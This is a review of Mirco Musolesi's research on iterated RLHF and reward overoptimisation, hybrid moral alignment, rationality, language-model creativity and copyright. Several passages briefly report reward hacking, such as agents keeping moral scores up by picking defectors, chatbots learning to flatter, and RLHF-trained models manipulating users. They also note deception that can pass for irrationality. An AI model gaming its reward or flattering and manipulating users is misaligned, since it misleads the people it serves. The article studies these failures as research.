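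Musolesi has also studied the learned rewards that Tennant's method is meant to replace. A model can learn to score highly on such a reward without giving better answers, which is called overoptimisation. One common remedy is to repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process and found that overoptimisation decreased, with gains levelling off after about three rounds, though some remained after the fourth.

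The process was most reliable when Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the language model from its original state each time. When they continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. They used a language model of 410 million parameters, even smaller than Gemma, and a larger reward model in place of human judges. People are less consistent, so the number of useful rounds could differ in practice.

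## Reviews and arguments about ethics, rationality and creativity in AI

### Combining rules and learning

The experiments with moral rewards put into practice an argument from *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, a manifesto that Tennant and colleagues first posted in 2023 and have since revised. It builds on a distinction that Wallach and colleagues had applied to machine morality, between top-down approaches, which give a machine explicit moral rules, and bottom-up approaches, which let it learn morality from data or experience. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi treat these as two ends of a scale, much as Tennant did in her Singapore talk. Most existing methods are at one end or the other, and the three researchers argue for hybrid approaches that combine the two.

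| Place on the scale | Example | What people specify | What the machine learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Logical rules for a robot | Every rule | Nothing about morality |
| Mostly rules | A supervisor program that removes forbidden actions before a learning agent chooses | The forbidden actions | How to do its task with the remaining actions |
| Middle | Intrinsic moral rewards | The reward formula | How to act so as to earn the reward |
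| Mostly learning | Constitutional AI, in which language models judge another model's answers | Principles in ordinary language | How the principles apply to each answer |
| Learning only | RLHF | No moral principle | The values implied by people's comparisons |

The manifesto uses Isaac Asimov's robot stories to show how rules fail. Asimov's most important law forbids robots to hurt people or let them get hurt. To obey it, a robot would need a definition of harm that covers every situation, and nobody has written one. A surgical robot, for example, has to cut its patient. Rules can also conflict. In one story, a robot stops moving because a step in either direction would bring it closer to breaking a law, which endangers its human colleagues. Ranking the rules might prevent such a deadlock, but people disagree about the ranking.

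Learning also fails in other ways. The manifesto's main example is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The overoptimisation in the RLHF experiments is one form of it. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them. Learning also takes a lot of experience, and an attacker can corrupt the training data.

In a hybrid approach, people state the principle openly and the agent learns how to apply it in situations they did not foresee. The principle can describe an outcome, such as a high combined score, instead of listing permitted acts. Regulators and users can read the principle, which is difficult with values a model has learned from thousands of comparisons. The agent can also keep learning if circumstances change.

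This is a good argument for making values explicit, but a stated principle can be badly specified too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes how some researchers, finding moral principles hard to write formally, looked for ways to avoid doing it, such as having machines imitate people. The hybrid approach brings that difficulty back. Tennant's norm-following agents came very close to reward hacking when they kept their moral scores up by choosing defectors as partners, even though their reward was explicit. But the explicit formula did help the researchers see why it had happened.

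Tennant and colleagues recommend checking for such failures by measuring things the reward leaves out. In a game, these could include the players' total points, how equally they share them, and how many the worse-off player gets. They acknowledge that their rewards simplify morality and depend on clear numerical payoffs. It is still unclear how to write a moral reward for an open-ended task, such as managing someone's correspondence. Two of the manifesto's four case studies are the group's own experiments with simple games, so the evidence for the approach is still narrow.

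In criticizing learning, the manifesto cites a concern that training a finished language model to be safe may only put a "safety wrapper" around it, which others could easily remove. This concern also applies to the manifesto's own method. Tennant also trained a finished model in the experiment with moral rewards, so the results may be just as easy to undo.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a more philosophical objection to an earlier hybrid proposal by Allen and colleagues. It accepts that combining the two approaches is a practical way to teach a machine, but argues that this "does not add up to genuine ethical reasoning". Much of this could be compatible with the manifesto, which is mostly about how agents behave. The objection matters more when an agent meets an unfamiliar case. Tennant's language models appeared less moral when the researchers swapped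 the meanings of two words, which suggests that the models had partly learned a habit.

### Who chooses the values

The manifesto calls the question of whose values an agent should follow "beyond the scope of the present paper". For now, it treats the values as interchangeable and says the system's user can supply them. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already criticised the field for studying alignment and neglecting value, although it also considered hybrid methods promising.

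Leaving the choice of values to users is reasonable for research that compares moral theories, but less satisfactory for a product, because the user is often not the person who needs protection. The manifesto's example is a system that decides on loans and should not consider an applicant's race or gender. The bank is the user of that system, so if it chooses the values, the applicant has no say. If the values are set by law instead, the bank can no longer swap them for others. The group also showed that the same method can instil bad values, by training agents to lower everyone's combined points.

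Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, partly revise the position. They acknowledge that fixed moral rewards are simple and cannot adapt to users with different preferences, and propose combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences. An agent would then respect its user's moral views but start from a foundation that anyone can inspect. The manifesto had mainly presented RLHF as an extreme to move away from, whereas the roadmap makes learned preferences part of the solution. This gives users a more realistic way to express their values than writing a formula, but it also makes conflicts more likely, since a user may want something that the foundation forbids. Someone still has to decide what the foundation contains and when it should prevail.

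### What counts as rational

The selfish agents in Musolesi's experiments were rational in the sense that they pursued their own points, yet they often ended up with fewer than cooperators did. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) examine what researchers mean by "rational" in their review *(Ir)rationality in AI*, which they later revised. Both planned the review, Macmillan-Scott wrote it, and Musolesi supervised.

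Musolesi and a co-author found no definition of rationality that serves every purpose. Economists usually call a choice rational if it maximises expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probability. Philosophers care more about whether a person's beliefs are justified. Psychologists disagree about whether mental shortcuts are errors or sensible ways to cope with limited time and knowledge. AI researchers have borrowed from all three fields. They also have to decide whether to judge an agent's reasoning or its behaviour, and mostly judge behaviour because it is easier to observe.

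The review separates four goals, which come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A chess program with a time limit illustrates the differences:

- **Perfect rationality:** the program makes the best possible move every time.
- **Calculative rationality:** it would eventually find the best move, but perhaps after its time has run out.
- **Bounded rationality:** it accepts the first move that is good enough.
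- **Bounded optimality:** it plays at least as well as any other program could with the same computing power and time.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider perfect rationality unrealistic in most settings. They think bounded optimality is the best framework in principle, but it is often hard to achieve, so bounded rationality is the more practical aim.

They then describe behaviour that departs from perfect rationality but can still produce the best result. Shortcuts help when time or information is short. A robot could catch a ball by calculating the ball's whole path from its speed and angle, or it could watch the ball while running towards it, as an athlete does, using only the angle of its gaze. Random actions help learners such as the Q-learning agents, and stop opponents from predicting an agent's moves in games such as rock, paper, scissors. An agent may also accept a lower expected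 profit to limit its losses against an opponent who does not play rationally.

Human biases can be useful too. Some researchers have built them into programs that learn well from small amounts of data. A machine that infers people's goals from their actions also performs better if it models their systematic mistakes instead of treating those mistakes as random noise.

Several of these examples are irrational only in a narrow sense. A learner that tries random actions to gain more later is still maximising its long-term reward, and choosing at random is the usual rational strategy in rock, paper, scissors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recognise this and advise caution with the word "irrational". The review is most useful as a warning to researchers to state their standard of rationality before calling an agent irrational.

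That warning matters particularly for language models. Researchers, including Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in 2024, have given these models psychological tests designed for people and found answers that look irrational. In their review, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, but people judge its output for truth and consistency, so a false statement can meet the training goal and still count as an error. They call this mismatch the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox".

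The paradox explains well why a fluent model may be wrong, but the explanation is less complete once developers add other kinds of training. The review cites evidence that RLHF can make models flatter or even manipulate users. Such a model earns a high reward, so the fault lies in the choice of reward, as in reward hacking.

The review ends with 18 open questions. One is how to tell an irrational agent from a deceptive one that only appears irrational, because mistaking deception for irrationality could be harmful. Another is whether AI should correct people's irrational choices or adapt to them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also note that most research on irrational opponents concerns conflict, and suggest adapting opponent shaping to secure cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi have since used opponent shaping to obtain cooperation with language models, although their agents were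 ordinary learners, not irrational ones.

### Whether language models are creative

Musolesi's work with Franceschelli applies a similar method to creativity, testing language models against definitions scholars developed for people. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) mainly uses three criteria from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who held that a creative product must be valuable, new and surprising.

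They accept that language models produce valuable work but find novelty harder to judge. A text may be new to whoever produced it or new in human history, and a model's output can sometimes be both. But models tend to write what is likely to follow the prompt, which keeps their output close to what people have already written.

Boden distinguished three kinds of surprise. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style, and transformational creativity changes the style itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi concluded that the models of the time could produce at most the first two. If a user asks for a poem about a mathematical theory, for example, the result may surprise a reader, but the surprising idea comes from the user.

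This conclusion depends on how developers trained those models, first to imitate existing text and then to match people's preferences. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that other training might make transformational creativity possible, so their argument does not show that later systems lack it.

Unlike human artists, the models they studied had no motive of their own for writing and did not learn from how their work was received. Franceschelli and Musolesi call such gaps "easy" problems because changes to training could in principle address them. The "hard" problem is whether a machine can intend to create something and be aware of doing so. This definition of creativity is defensible, but it means that the quality of a poem or any other work can never by itself show whether its producer was creative.

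In 2023 the two of them observed that developers do not train language models directly for value or novelty. Their 2025 paper, *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, addresses one of the easy problems by proposing a score for the value and originality of generated text, which could help to improve the text. They still argue that machines cannot directly replicate typical features of human creativity, such as an artist's active part in the process.

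Franceschelli and Musolesi expect language models to have a positive effect overall. They think the models will change the work of writers and journalists without replacing them, but warn that some professional writing jobs may disappear. The paper offers no employment data to support these predictions.

### Copyright in generative models

In *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) had already examined whether developers may legally train models on protected works and who owns what the models produce.

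In the United States, the first question depends on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Extracting general patterns from many works can reasonably be called fair, but a generative model may learn from authors' expressive choices and then compete with those authors. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore considered the matter unsettled.

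A 2019 European Union directive was clearer. It lets research organisations copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access to them, and lets others do so unless the copyright holder has reserved the right. Franceschelli and Musolesi supported this opt-out on ethical grounds but doubted that a developer could check for it on every item in a huge dataset. They suggested that licences should state whether they permit training.

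They also argued that a model's stored numbers do not usually count as a copy of its training data, but might if the model had learned to reproduce particular works. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) instead argues for shifting attention from what a model has memorised to whether its output reproduces protected expression. It adds that memorisation can even be useful evidence that a phrase is generic, since a model may reproduce a phrase because it is common to many works. This is a strong objection to treating memorisation alone as infringement, but it is compatible with Franceschelli and Musolesi's advice that developers should test their systems for accidental plagiarism.

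They found that in most countries nobody held copyright in a work made entirely by a machine. They proposed giving the copyright to the user, much as an employer owns the work of an employee. They reasoned that the user causes the work to exist and needs an incentive to publish it, while the programmer only makes it possible. They also feared that clients would choose free machine-made works over better human ones.

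Critics of such protection worry that it would encourage a flood of poor work and harm human artists. Franceschelli and Musolesi replied that good human work would then stand out more easily. Their 2023 paper weakens this reply, because it lists the difficulty of telling human work from machine work as a threat.

Musolesi's explicit policy proposals concern copyright. The University of Bologna lists "AI and society" among his research keywords, but there are no known interviews or public statements by him on AI risk or broader AI regulation.
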